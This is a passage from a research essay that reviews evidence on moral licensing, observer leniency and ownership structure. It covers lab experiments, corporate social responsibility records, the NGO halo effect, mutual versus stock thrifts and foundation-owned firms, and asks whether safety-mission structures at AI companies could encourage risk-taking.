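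Pressure from the employer may change the result. Chicago Booth describes research by Yam, Klotz, He and Reynolds in which employees who helped colleagues or took on extra duties because they felt pushed came to feel entitled. They later reported more petty misconduct, such as taking office supplies or mocking a coworker. Employees who helped for their own reasons didn't develop this sense of entitlement. Much of the evidence comes from surveys in Chinese and American workplaces, so other differences between the employees could explain the pattern. But it suggests that if a company makes displays of commitment to its mission a condition of promotion, its staff might come to feel entitled too.

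### Statements about merit

Declaring values in a charter is different from giving money away. Among the closest experiments to adopting a charter are the three in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, a 2010 article by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard. In these experiments, 445 people with managerial experience read profiles of employees at an imaginary company and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. The profiles included a man and a woman with equally good performance reviews. Some participants read company core values that stressed rewarding merit, while the others read values without that emphasis.

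In all three experiments, participants at the company that stressed merit gave the man a larger bonus than the equally good woman. The emphasis on merit apparently made them less even-handed. Castilla and Benard suggest that managers who work for a fair company may feel they have already shown themselves to be fair, which is the credentials mechanism. They might then examine their own judgments less closely.

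This setup resembles an AI company's safety charter in several ways. The declared value and the later wrong were in the same area, the wrong was a judgment call that managers could defend, and it harmed someone other than the employer. The company's owners wouldn't have noticed that one employee lost a few dollars and another gained a few. The credentials theory predicts licensing under these conditions.

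Stressing merit could have this effect without making anyone feel morally licensed, however. A company that talks about merit may lead managers to trust their first impressions, and so to act on a mild bias in favor of men. The other company had stated values too, and if those values made managers more careful about bias, the difference between the companies would exaggerate the harm done by stressing merit. A company with no stated values would provide a better baseline. The managers were also deciding about fictional employees and knew that nobody would receive the bonuses.

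### Diversity structures and the credibility of complaints

Companies also set up formal structures to enforce their values. In their 2013 article *Presumed Fair*, Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues reported six experiments on how such structures affect people's judgments of a company. They described companies with a diversity policy, diversity training or a diversity award, and otherwise similar companies without one. The participants were white people judging a company's treatment of racial minorities, or men judging its treatment of women.

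Participants thought companies with diversity structures treated minorities or women more fairly, even when shown clear evidence of unfair hiring, promotion or pay. They were also less likely to recognize discrimination and reacted more harshly to employees who complained about it.

This is observer leniency toward an organization. Some leniency would be reasonable if companies with diversity training do discriminate less. But the participants also had information about how the company had treated people, which should have counted for much more than the existence of a policy.

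An engineer at an AI company who says managers rushed a model's testing might meet the same reaction. Colleagues who trust the company's benefit trust and frontier safety policy might see the engineer as disloyal. The trust and the policy would then weaken one of the checks the company relies on, even if no executive felt licensed to behave badly.

In the experiments on observers described earlier, those who identified with the victim were less forgiving. Identifying with the victim may not have the same effect when a company has diversity structures. *It's Fair for Us*, a 2015 article by Laura Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, reported that women, too, thought companies with these structures were fairer to women, despite evidence that women were disadvantaged there. The article extends the earlier finding but isn't an independent retest, because the two research teams overlap.

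### Credit for what other members did

Maryam Kouchaki tested vicarious licensing in a 2011 article, *Vicarious Moral Licensing*. In one study, participants who learned that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to say that a job suited white people better than African Americans. In another, participants who learned that other members of their group had chosen a Hispanic applicant in an earlier task then rated a Hispanic applicant less favorably for a different job. In a further study, participants who identified strongly with the group members who had behaved well showed more prejudice.

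The first of these studies resembles the situation of an AI researcher who hears that their company is the responsible one in its industry. The finding about identification is also relevant, because mission-locked companies try to hire people who believe in the mission. This finding conflicts with Effron and Conway's suggestion that people who consider morality central to their identity should be less prone to licensing. Perhaps committed employees both care about a cause and take pride in a group that supports it, and the two have different effects.

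Kouchaki's results call for caution. The second tasks resemble Monin and Miller's police job, where Xiao and colleagues found that participants' own earlier choices had almost no effect. It would be surprising if other people's choices licensed participants more than their own did. Kouchaki, Castilla and Benard, and Kaiser and colleagues also all published before registered reports became common in psychology, so their results deserve the same skepticism as other experiments from that period until large, independent retests confirm them.

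### From gig workers to executives

The online workers in the field experiments had known their employer for only a few minutes and had no role in its good works. Executives may have spent years building a company and defending its mission in public. Their greater involvement could give them more to feel proud of, and so more license, or more to lose by acting against the mission. The experiments don't show which, because none varied how involved people were with their employer.

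The wrongs were also tiny. A worker who invented survey answers gained 25 cents and cost a start-up the same amount. Someone might lie for a quarter and still refuse to release a dangerous model. An executive might also be more willing to release the model than to lie for a quarter, since the release would bring much more gain and the executive can usually find respectable reasons for it. Castilla and Benard's managers faced a decision more like this one, but they had no money or reputation at stake.

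A more important difference is who is harmed. In the experiments by List and Momeni and by Burbano and Chiles, workers who cheated harmed the employer that had just done good. Gratitude may make people hesitate to cheat a generous employer, and they would then look morally consistent even if they would have cheated a stranger. An executive who cuts safety testing short helps the company, at least in the short run, and puts the public at risk. Gratitude and loyalty to the company would therefore favor the risky decision.

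Burbano and Chiles think that messages about values worked by making employees feel that they shared the employer's interests. They distinguish the misconduct they studied from misconduct that benefits the employer, which they did not test. Their results could be unwelcome for AI companies, because an engineer who strongly believes that the company's success is good for the world may work honestly for it and still agree to expose other people to risks on its behalf.

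Real companies also attract particular people, which these experiments prevented by assigning the messages at random, usually after workers had accepted the job. Chicago Booth describes a study by Hedblom, Hickman and List in which applicants received different descriptions of the same kind of data-entry work. Saying that the work would help underprivileged children increased interest in the job by 26%, nearly as much as the 33% increase from offering $15 an hour instead of $11. The people who accepted the job with a social purpose were also more productive. A mission can therefore change a company's conduct by changing who works there, even if it doesn't change how any individual behaves.

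A more relevant experiment would combine the strengths of these designs. Researchers could recruit managers and engineers from technology companies and ask them whether they would release a product after an ambiguous safety test. Some would read that a benefit trust elects the company's directors, and others would read an equally long description of ordinary directors with no mention of a mission. A third group could read that they had helped set up the trust, which would test Burbano and Chiles's explanation. If the effect is only about 0.14, the researchers would need roughly 800 people per group, and that many managers and engineers would be hard to recruit.

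## Company records of good works and later misconduct

Researchers have also looked for licensing in the records of real companies, usually by asking whether companies that do more good works, or whose chief executives win more praise, later cause more harm. Several studies have found that they do. But companies choose their own good works, so these studies lack the random assignment of an experiment, and other features of business could produce the same pattern.

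There are also few such studies. For *Moral Licensing and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2022), Feldmann, Halfina and colleagues searched for research from 2012 to 2021 and found only 14 relevant articles, three of which contained no new data. They describe the results of only one study of company records, by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong.

### Good works at 49 large companies

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied the 49 companies in the 2002 Fortune 500, including IBM, Nike and Pepsi, whose chief executives had received a reasonable amount of press coverage. Companies that had done more good works later behaved more irresponsibly. Nealon, in an account for the University of California, Riverside, puts the ratio at roughly one harmful action for every five good ones.

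The link was stronger at companies whose chief executives displayed a moral image in public. Ormiston and Wong call this moral identity symbolization, the degree to which people express their morality through their actions. They argue that good works give leaders moral credits, which they then use up by treating workers, customers or communities worse.

Nealon illustrates moral licensing with BP, whose chief executive announced in 2008 that its safety record was among the best in the industry. In 2010 managers missed warning signs before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people. AI companies with safety missions raise a similar worry, but the BP case can't show that pride in the safety record contributed to the disaster.

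Forty-nine companies are too few for a precise estimate. A correlation measures the strength of a link on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. Among 49 companies, a correlation of 0.30 would have a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.54. The result about moral image is even less certain, because it depends on differences within this small group. If half the companies showed no link, the correlation among the other half would have to exceed about 0.5 for the difference to be statistically significant.

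### Company size and news coverage

Large companies tend to have more charity programs and more lawsuits than small ones. The invented example below shows how company size alone could make good works seem to lead to harm.

| Company | Good works this year | Harmful acts next year |
|---|---|---|
| Small company A | 2 | 1 |
| Small company B | 4 | 1 |
| Large company C | 17 | 4 |
| Large company D | 19 | 4 |

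Company B does more good works than company A but no more harm, and the same is true of D compared with C. But a researcher who ignored size and drew the best-fitting line through all four companies would find about one more harmful act for every five additional good works. That is the ratio Nealon reports, even though the example involves no moral licensing.

Researchers can deal with size by adjusting for it or by comparing each company with itself in different years. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, did both for nearly 3,000 American companies from 1991 to 2005. When they adjusted for assets, sales and number of employees, a one standard deviation increase in harm went with a 0.19 standard deviation increase in good works the following year. When they compared each company only with itself, the increase was 0.10. Lasting differences between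 companies therefore seem to account for about half of the link.

News coverage is harder to account for. Kotchen and Moon used ratings from KLD, a research firm that was then the most common source of data for academic work on corporate responsibility. KLD's analysts recorded about 80 strengths and concerns as present or absent, using public records, media reports, company advertising, surveys and site visits. Reporters pay more attention to famous companies, so analysts probably hear about more of those companies' good works and more of their wrongs.

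Ormiston and Wong selected companies based on press coverage of their chief executives, so publicity is a particular concern in their study. Chief executives who present themselves as moral may also attract closer scrutiny, much as philanthropic companies seem to draw more criticism when they overpay their leaders. The stronger link between good works and later misconduct at these executives' companies might come from reporters finding more misconduct rather than executives committing more.

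Another weakness of KLD's ratings is that the environmental strengths they recorded didn't predict companies' later performance. Kotchen and Moon attribute this finding to Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, who compared the environmental ratings with records of toxic emissions and regulatory compliance. The concerns KLD recorded did summarize past performance well. A company with many recorded strengths may therefore have done little good but publicized it well.

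### Harm that comes before good works

Kotchen and Moon studied the link in the opposite direction from Ormiston and Wong, arguing that companies do good works to offset harm they have already done. For example, a chemical company might give money to local schools after a leak. The link was stronger in industries that tend to face more public scrutiny, such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals. Companies with poor corporate governance (the way owners and directors control a company) seemed to do more good works in other areas instead of reforming it.

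This reverse causation can look like licensing. Suppose a factory pollutes a river in 2000, the company pays for a public park in 2001, and the factory is still polluting it in 2002. A researcher who looks only at 2001 and 2002 sees a good deed followed by harm. To rule out reverse causation, researchers need to account for the earlier harm and show that harm increased after the good deed.

But Kotchen and Moon's findings don't rule out licensing. A scandal could prompt a company to do good works, and those good works could later license its leaders to be careless, as in the cycle Bouzzine and Lueg describe. Harm and good works could also both rise because a company is expanding or entering a new business.

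### Good works as insurance

A company may also do good works because it expects to need forgiveness. In *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) reasoned that people who think well of a company will judge it less harshly after a bad event, and they tested whether good works protect shareholders when one occurs. They found this protection for good works aimed at society at large, but not for those aimed at a company's trading partners.

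Insurance could link good works with later harm in two ways. A company in a dangerous business has more reason to protect itself with good works, just as people who live near rivers have more reason to buy flood insurance. The danger of the business would then lead to both the good works and the later harm. Alternatively, executives who expect the public to be lenient may take more risk because the likely penalty is smaller. The good works would then increase the harm, even if they didn't make the executives feel any better about themselves.

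None of the studies of company records rules out this second possibility. A researcher could test it by looking at good works that the public never hears about, which could license executives who know about them but couldn't protect the company's reputation. But ratings mostly record good works that companies have made public. An AI company's benefit trust is public too, so if the company took more risk after creating one, its leaders might be relying on public goodwill rather than moral credit.

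### Award-winning chief executives

In *Moral Licensing at the Top*, Bouwman and Indriawan (2025) asked whether companies pollute more after their chief executives win prestigious business awards. Studying awards has one advantage over studying good works because outsiders choose the winners, so a company can't simply give its chief executive an award to make up for past harm or prepare for future harm.

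The study covered 1,405 companies listed in the United States between 2005 and 2022. Its sample included 239 chief executives who won an award, most often from Ernst & Young, Forbes or Fortune. The study measured pollution as the estimated cost of the damage from each company's air pollutants, including those from its supply chain.

The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in pollution at the winners' companies with the change at other companies over the same period. The estimated effect was about 14% more pollution at the winners' companies relative to the other companies, with a plausible range of about 6% to 26%. This estimate adjusts for company size, profitability, and lasting differences between companies and between chief executives.

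Bouwman and Indriawan also used a method that allows for awards in different years, which gave a much larger average increase of 53%. But its estimates for the years before the award, which should be close to zero, climb steadily from −17% five years before to 18% one year before. A combined test of those years found no reliable difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The estimate for the fifth year after the award implies more than four times the expected pollution, which is hard to believe.

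Growth could explain some of this. A growing company makes more goods, which creates more pollution and often more profit, and its chief executive becomes a natural candidate for an award. Bouwman and Indriawan found that higher pollution went with better financial performance. They adjusted for revenue, but their main analysis used revenue from the year before the pollution, so growth between the two years could look like an effect of the award. When they used figures from the same year, the effect was slightly smaller but still statistically significant, so growth may not be the whole explanation.

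The pollution figures are also partly estimates that rely on industry averages, so they may miss the decisions that matter here, such as a manager's choice to delay maintenance on a filter.

The result seemed to depend on how chief executives were paid. At companies that paid them entirely in cash, pollution fell by an estimated 5% after an award. At companies that paid them entirely in shares, options and other non-cash rewards, it rose by an estimated 10% or so. Bouwman and Indriawan call the difference statistically significant, but their published figures imply a *p*-value of about 0.07. They argue that an award gives executives a license and equity pay gives them a reason to use it. But equity pay could also encourage cost-cutting without any license, especially if an award makes shareholders less willing to oppose the chief executive, and Bouwman and Indriawan cite evidence that awards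 have this effect.

A business award is also probably not a moral credit. The awards in the study recognized professional success, and none recognized environmental performance. Bouwman and Indriawan respond that achievement, like virtue, can free leaders from ordinary constraints, and they give Steve Jobs and Elon Musk as examples. That may be true, but it is a theory about status or entitlement rather than moral credit, since winning Entrepreneur of the Year is neither a good deed nor a display of good character. A better test would compare these winners with chief executives who won awards for environmental work. If moral credit matters, pollution should rise more after the environmental awards.

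In another study that Bouwman and Indriawan cite, Chu and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese companies developing green technology often cut back on charitable giving and employee welfare. Green technology is a more plausible source of moral credit than a business award, but developing it also costs money, so these companies may have had less left for other good works.

### Companies that do better than expected

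In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues studied how companies respond to their own social performance. They assumed that managers compare it with the level they hope to reach, which the researchers estimated from the company's past performance and that of similar companies. Managers whose company exceeds that level would be expected to feel more moral and license themselves to behave less morally, while those whose company falls short would be expected to try to make up for it.

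The company records fit this prediction. In one version of the analysis in the article's *Supplementary Document*, each point above the aspiration was associated with a rise of about half a point in irresponsibility the next year and a fall of about 0.13 points in good works. Companies below their aspiration moved in the opposite direction. These links were nearly twice as strong when Perkins and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences in company size can't explain them.

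However, these findings might reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a company's score varies by chance around 50. In a year when it scores 60, it will probably exceed its aspiration, and the next year's score will probably be lower even if its managers feel and behave exactly as before.

Perkins and colleagues repeated the analysis with RepRisk, an index of companies' exposure to scandals and other risks to their reputation. When a company's risk was below the expected level, it later rose by about one point for each point of the gap, as would happen in a full return to normal. RepRisk also draws on media reports, so using it doesn't remove the problem of news coverage either.

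Some of their other results are harder to attribute to chance variation. Companies reacted less strongly to exceeding their aspiration when short-term investors, who may leave managers less freedom to act on their feelings, held more of their shares. The reaction was stronger under chief executives who placed more value on achievement and control, although for irresponsibility the difference was just short of statistically significant. These findings partly support an explanation based on managers' decisions, but they don't show that the managers felt morally licensed.

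### Refunds and early recalls

In a 2024 study, Alfred Liu and colleagues examined decisions closer to those an AI company might face. Using records up to 2014, they looked at whether companies recalled unsafe consumer products in the United States proactively or passively, and whether they offered customers a full refund or replacement, or something cheaper such as a repair kit or a discount.

Companies with a strong CSR record were more likely to compensate customers fully but less likely to recall products proactively. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity. Customers can easily tell whether they got their money back, but outsiders have more trouble judging whether a company should have acted sooner, because managers can say they were waiting for better evidence. This fits the credentials theory. At an AI company with a safety mission, the equivalent might be a delay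 in withdrawing a model when the first signs of trouble are hard to interpret.

The combination of generous refunds and slow recalls is more informative than a general link between good works and harm. Neither a wish to insure against blame nor a wish to repair past damage would obviously lead a company to do both. But a company that cares mainly about its image might, since customers notice refunds more than early recalls. Managers with a good record might also be slower to believe their product is dangerous. Large companies might afford refunds more easily and decide more slowly, so the result also depends on how well the researchers adjusted for size.

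### What the managers were thinking

Moral licensing is a claim about why people act, and company records don't contain their reasons. A manager who delayed a recall may have felt that the company's good works excused the delay, doubted the complaints, or followed a lawyer's advice. The recall notice would look the same in each case. Ratings and pollution figures don't show the reasons either. To observe licensing itself, researchers would have to measure how executives saw themselves after the good deed and show that this changed their later decision.

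Perkins and colleagues tried to do this in experiments, most of them with managers, who imagined running a company. In some experiments, the managers read that the company's social performance was better than expected, worse than expected, or neither. In others, the researchers directly made participants feel more or less moral. Participants then decided about good works and about a harmful choice, such as using a cheaper supplier with questionable practices. The table shows the averages for the harmful choice, where higher numbers mean more irresponsible decisions.

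| Experiment | Participants | Good performance or high moral self-image | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, one company each | 415 | 43.5 | 35.8 |
| Managers, three companies each | 81 | 22.6 | 27.9 |
| Repeat with revised wording | 88 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| Managers' self-image changed directly | 217 | 46.8 | 40.7 |
| Students' self-image changed directly | 689 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

Only the experiment with 415 managers showed reliable licensing, with an effect size of about 0.34. In that experiment, the decisions were linked to the managers' opinion of the company rather than of themselves, and even that link was uncertain for the harmful choice. In the two experiments where managers each judged three companies, good company performance improved the managers' moral self-image, but a better self-image didn't lead to more harmful choices, and in the repeat experiment it led to slightly fewer.

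The results for good works fit the theory a little better. In the experiment with 81 managers, those who felt more moral gave less of the company's budget to good works. But most of the experiments showed compensation rather than licensing, since people with a low self-image gave more than the neutral group and those with a high self-image gave about as much.

The University of New Hampshire's *New study examines the decision-making process of company executives* (2023) describes a survey of 115 Chinese executives by Jun Li and colleagues. The executives estimated how likely "leaders similar to you" were to behave in various unethical ways, such as raising the price of essential goods after a natural disaster. Among executives with weaker altruistic values, a company's good works were associated with thinking in terms of moral licensing and with more unethical answers. Executives with stronger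 altruistic values were more likely to think about how their decisions would affect others, and they gave fewer unethical answers.

This may help explain why the same corporate mission could make one executive bolder and another more careful. But the researchers didn't assign good works or values at random, so the survey can't show that either caused the answers. Executives who wanted to seem altruistic could also have given more flattering answers to every question. The survey asked about similar leaders, which makes it easier to admit to bad behavior, but some executives may have described what they had seen colleagues do rather than what they would do themselves.

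## Risk-taking and misconduct in charities, foundation-owned firms and benefit corporations

Unlike good works or awards, a charter or a benefit trust stays in place for years. Charities, customer-owned financial firms and foundation-owned companies have worked under comparable arrangements for decades, so their record may show how a lasting structure affects conduct. Interviews with charity workers suggest that believing in an organization's goodness helps people excuse wrongdoing. But in direct comparisons of ownership forms, firms without ordinary shareholders mostly took less financial risk.

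### The NGO halo effect

Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, a researcher at the Rotterdam School of Management, used to advise non-governmental organizations (NGOs), mostly charities, on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. In *The NGO Halo effect*, she recalls that many of these NGOs had proper rules and procedures that didn't always work. She began to wonder whether people neglected the rules because they assumed anyone working for a good cause would behave well.

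Her theory is that people in NGOs can glorify three things, each of which excuses wrongdoing. People who glorify the mission may think it justifies bad means, which she calls moral justification. Those who glorify the organization's morals may put its values above the law or other people's norms (moral superiority). Those who glorify their colleagues may see no need to check on them (moral naivety). Some of her interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels".

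*How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs* (de Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues, 2024) reports 151 cases of unethical behavior, collected in interviews with 34 staff and volunteers from NGOs around the world. Corrupt hiring, such as favoring friends or relatives, came up most often, in 47% of the interviews. The researchers linked 92% of the cases to the halo effect: 45% to moral naivety, 25% to moral superiority and 22% to moral justification. The moral justification cases often involved falsified reports to donors.

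The 92% is the share of cases that the researchers could fit into their framework. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the halo was the sole or main cause of any case. If a charity's director hires a cousin and nobody objects, the case can count as moral naivety, while the same thing at a furniture company would be ordinary nepotism. The study included no companies for comparison. It also started from cases of wrongdoing, so it can't show whether people who glorify their mission behave worse than people who don't.

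In *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, de Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure the halo. Two survey studies with 804 participants in total found a correlation between the halo and unethical behavior, which de Bruin Cardoso describes as moderate in *The Dark Side of the NGO Halo*.

That link could also run from misconduct to the halo. In a comment quoted in May (2024), *'NGO halo effect' associated with unethical behaviour in & by charities*, De Bruin Cardoso suggests that people who identify with a charity may find it easier to play down misconduct than to question their own goodness. By the same reasoning, employees who see misconduct and decide to stay might start praising the mission more to convince themselves they were right to stay. Researchers would have to follow people over time to find out which came first.

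In an essay on recent British scandals, de Bruin Cardoso (2025) argues that "good" organizations are particularly prone to bad behavior. Her examples include the Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted nearly 1,000 people who ran its branches, and the Church of England, which covered up allegations of child abuse. But she also names Volkswagen and Barings Bank as ordinary companies that had scandals. To show that good organizations are more prone to misconduct, she would need to compare how often it occurs in similar charities and companies.

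The halo effect also overlaps only partly with moral licensing. Moral naivety resembles observer leniency, because people trust their colleagues too much to look closely at what they do. In moral justification, people believe the mission requires the act, rather than treating past goodness as an excuse for it. For example, an executive could shorten a safety test because a more reckless rival might otherwise win, without feeling any moral license.

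### Savings institutions with and without shareholders

Some of the best evidence on ownership and risk comes from American thrifts, which are savings institutions that lend mainly for housing. A mutual thrift belongs to its depositors and has no tradable shares, while a stock thrift belongs to investors. Both follow the same regulations, so comparing them isolates the effect of ownership unusually well. Some mutuals also began with a social mission, since philanthropists founded the early savings banks to give working-class people a safe place for their money.

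*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that stock thrifts had more variable profits than mutuals from 1982 to 1988, when many thrifts failed. Mutuals that converted to stock ownership also moved into riskier assets, and their profits became more variable.

Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reported similar results in 1992 for New England, where many thrifts had converted during a property boom. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) covers 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts across the country, 743 of them mutuals. In both periods, stock thrifts failed much more often than mutuals.

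| Measure | Mutual thrifts | Stock thrifts |
|---|---|---|
| Failed after 1983, New England (Simons) | 4% | 11% |
| Loan losses in 1990, larger New England savings banks (Simons; stock figure covers 1986–87 conversions) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Failed 2007–13, United States (Balla and colleagues) | 2.3% | 11.5% |

Because stock and mutual thrifts also differed in other ways, Balla and colleagues adjusted for size, capital, types of loan and the severity of the local downturn. Their figures imply that an otherwise average thrift had about a 4.4% chance of failing if investors owned it and 1.7% if depositors did. The adjusted gap is smaller than the raw one, but it may understate the effect of ownership, because the adjustment removes differences in lending that ownership could have caused.

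They therefore also looked at the thrifts' behavior during the boom that preceded the failures. Construction and land development loans were the only type that predicted failure. Between 2001 and 2006, mutuals increased the share of their assets in these loans by about 1.8 percentage points less than stock thrifts did. Mutuals also grew more slowly and relied less on deposits bought through brokers, which tend to accompany risky lending. At first, mutuals also seemed less likely to have their capital wiped out by bad earnings, but that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the many stock thrifts that had left the sample, mostly because other institutions bought them.

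Thrifts were not randomly assigned an ownership form, so bolder managers may simply have preferred stock ownership. Simons found some evidence of this in New England, where thrifts that converted to stock ownership in 1986 and 1987 had already held more risky loans than other mutuals. The gap widened after they converted, which suggests that conversion also increased risk. In a second 1997 paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, Esty compared two thrifts that had been similar until 1983. One became riskier only after converting to stock ownership, and it eventually failed.

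But conversion also brought in a lot of new money, which managers had to invest. Some of the extra risk may have come from lending that money too quickly, and a mutual that received a similar sum might have made the same mistake. *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* also reports that converting thrifts reduced one kind of risk, their exposure to changes in interest rates. Its explanation is that firms with a limit on their total risk cut the risks that earn them nothing extra and take more of the risks that do.

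### Why owners may prefer more risk

Economists attribute the difference between mutual and stock thrifts to shareholders' financial incentives rather than anyone's moral self-image. Suppose a thrift has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $94 million, which leaves $6 million for its shareholders. It can make safe loans that earn $1 million, or it can back a property development that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million. On average the development loses $1 million. But if it fails, the shareholders lose only their $6 million, and the government's deposit insurer pays the other $6 million. Because the insurer bears part of the loss, the shareholders end up with an average of $8 million if the thrift backs the development (either $16 million or nothing), compared with $7 million if it makes the safe loans.

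Managers of a mutual thrift have much less reason to gamble. The thrift has no shares to give them, so they get little of any gain, and they could lose their jobs if it fails. Depositors rarely vote, and no outside investor can buy the thrift to replace its managers. Economists have long complained that this protects lazy or overpaid managers, but it also lets managers be cautious.

Sharma, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, studied what happened when the government stopped rescuing troubled savings and loan associations, a common type of thrift. Stock associations moved toward safer assets, but mutual ones had little need to because they hadn't taken excessive risks even when a rescue was possible. This supports the economists' explanation, because changing who would bear the losses mainly affected the associations whose shareholders stood to gain.

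Managers also had a personal reason to convert. Simons reports that managers and directors bought about 20% of the shares in conversions, while fewer than 5% of depositors used their right to buy any. Among 55 New England thrifts that converted in 1986, shares had risen by an average of 62% by March 1987. A year later, after a stock market crash, the average gain among the 50 still trading was 7%. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is probably the value of employees' and executives' own shares, a temptation that a safety mission doesn't remove.

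Any moral license that managers drew from the mutuals' social origins was too weak to outweigh these incentives, though the thrift records don't rule out a small effect. By the 2000s, many of these managers probably saw themselves as local bankers rather than people with a special moral purpose.

### Insurers and foundation-owned companies

Insurance companies can also belong either to their customers or to investors. *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures* (Lamm-Tennant and Starks, 1993) compared the two forms in American property and liability insurance. It measured risk by how much each company's loss ratio (losses from claims relative to premiums) varied from year to year between 1980 and 1987, according to *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance* (Born, Gentry and colleagues, 1998). Stock insurers, which investors own, had more variable ratios and did relatively more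 business in the riskier states and types of insurance.

Taking more risk isn't necessarily worse conduct here, since risky customers need insurance too. Mutual insurers may also be cautious because they can't sell shares to recover from a bad year. NAMIC's *2018 Mutual Factor* (2018), a report by an insurance trade association, calculates that in 2017 mutuals held $1.89 in reserve funds for every dollar of premiums, compared with $1.64 at other insurers. The larger reserves protect policyholders, but a company that can't raise money quickly would need them whatever its values.

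Foundation-owned companies are a closer match for an AI company with a nonprofit parent. They sell ordinary products in competitive markets, but a self-governing foundation owns them. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example. Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, estimates that such companies account for 5% to 10% of Denmark's economy, most of its stock market value and most of its corporate research. This form of ownership can therefore work in large companies that develop new technology.

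In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less than others, replace their managers less often and score higher on an index of long-term behavior. Less debt makes a company less likely to go bankrupt when sales fall. This caution doesn't seem to have hurt their performance much. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, used accounts from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest.

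Selection is a problem here too, because the low debt could reflect the kind of company that ends up with a foundation rather than anything the foundation does. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and a profitable company has less need to borrow. Still, the Danish results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a protected purpose generally makes managers reckless, at least with the company's money.

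### When the structure needs outside money

Mutual ownership made thrifts safer, but it often didn't last. In *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts*, Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox report that the number of mutual thrifts fell from 3,856 in 1974 to 979 in 1995, and their share of all thrift assets fell from 84% to 17%. High interest rates had caused heavy losses, and mutuals couldn't issue shares to replace the lost capital. Regulators refused to let many of them count certain bonds as capital instead, and encouraged them to convert to stock ownership.

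Later conversions usually involved healthy thrifts, and the attraction was the net worth they had already built up. In an example from Crofton and colleagues, a mutual with $6 million of net worth converts by selling $6 million of new shares, and the cash goes into the thrift. The buyers own a thrift worth $12 million, for which they paid $6 million. The old depositors get nothing unless they buy shares, so the better a mutual has done, the more insiders and outside investors stand to gain from converting it.

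Since 1987, American law has allowed a mutual to set up a holding company that sells a minority stake to investors while the depositors keep control. This resembles an AI company that sells shares while a trust or charity keeps the power to choose its directors. Balla and colleagues identified 67 of these hybrids in 2006. The typical hybrid had less capital, more construction lending and faster growth than the typical mutual, but it was more cautious than the typical stock thrift in all three respects. One of the 67 failed between 2007 and 2013, and one or two would have failed at the rate for mutuals in general. This record is encouraging, but it can't show whether outside investors made the hybrids riskier.

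### Benefit corporations and certified B Corps

A benefit corporation has a public purpose, but its shareholders still receive the profits and can sell their shares, and it can pay its managers in stock. Its incentives are therefore closer to a stock thrift's than to a mutual's. The evidence on mutuals and foundations gives little reason to expect that becoming a benefit corporation makes a company take less risk. An AI company with this legal form and a benefit trust has a further safeguard, but its investors and employees still gain from growth.

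People often confuse benefit corporations, which are a legal form, with certified B Corps. Certification is a private label that B Lab, a nonprofit, gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. A company can have the legal form, the label or both.

A study of moral licensing could track companies' legal violations before and after certification and compare them with those of similar companies that were certified a few years later. Comparing certified companies with ordinary ones would provide little evidence about licensing, because companies have to meet the standards before they can use the label and so should have fewer violations even if certification changes nothing. Even with the before-and-after comparison, a company might make a special effort to pass and later slip back to its usual standard, which would look like licensing.

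### Financial risk and danger to the public

A company can be financially cautious and still endanger other people. The studies of thrifts, insurers and Danish companies measured failures, debt and unstable earnings, which mostly matter to a company's owners, customers and creditors. An AI company with no debt and plenty of cash could still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. A chemical company that neglected its safety valves to save money might even look financially stronger until an accident happened.

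In banking, the two kinds of risk are at least connected, because a failed thrift costs its deposit insurer money and can hurt the local economy. Regulators also inspect thrifts and require them to hold capital. An AI company might cause harm far greater than its own value, and its shareholders would lose no more than they had invested. The reasoning in the property development example then applies more strongly. Removing shareholders' control could weaken the incentive to gamble, but only if the people who replace them in control don't share in the gains.

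Another reason the managers of mutual thrifts were cautious was that caution protected their jobs. An AI company that holds back a model might lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor, while releasing it might cause no visible harm for years. A manager who mainly wanted the company to survive could therefore favor releasing the model. Believing that the mission depends on the company's survival would make that choice easier to defend.

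Most of the organizations in these studies never faced a race to develop a new technology. The housing boom put some pressure on mutual thrifts, which also increased their construction lending, though less than their competitors did. But a mutual could turn down a developer, grow more slowly and still have plenty of home buyers to lend to when the boom ended. An AI company that falls behind may not be able to raise the money for its next model.

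## What AI companies did after adopting mission-locked structures

OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened safety promises since adopting mission-locked structures, but they have also both delayed training or held back a model at some disadvantage to themselves. Google DeepMind and Meta, which have no such structure, weakened similar promises. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a legal mission and dropped it about a year later. Most of the record comes from the companies' own documents, so it shows what they promised more clearly than what they did.

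### Telling risk from growth

An AI company takes more risk when it tests less before using or releasing a model, weakens a promise that would have held a model back, or trains more capable models faster than it improves its safeguards. Gaining customers or selling shares does not by itself count as taking more risk.

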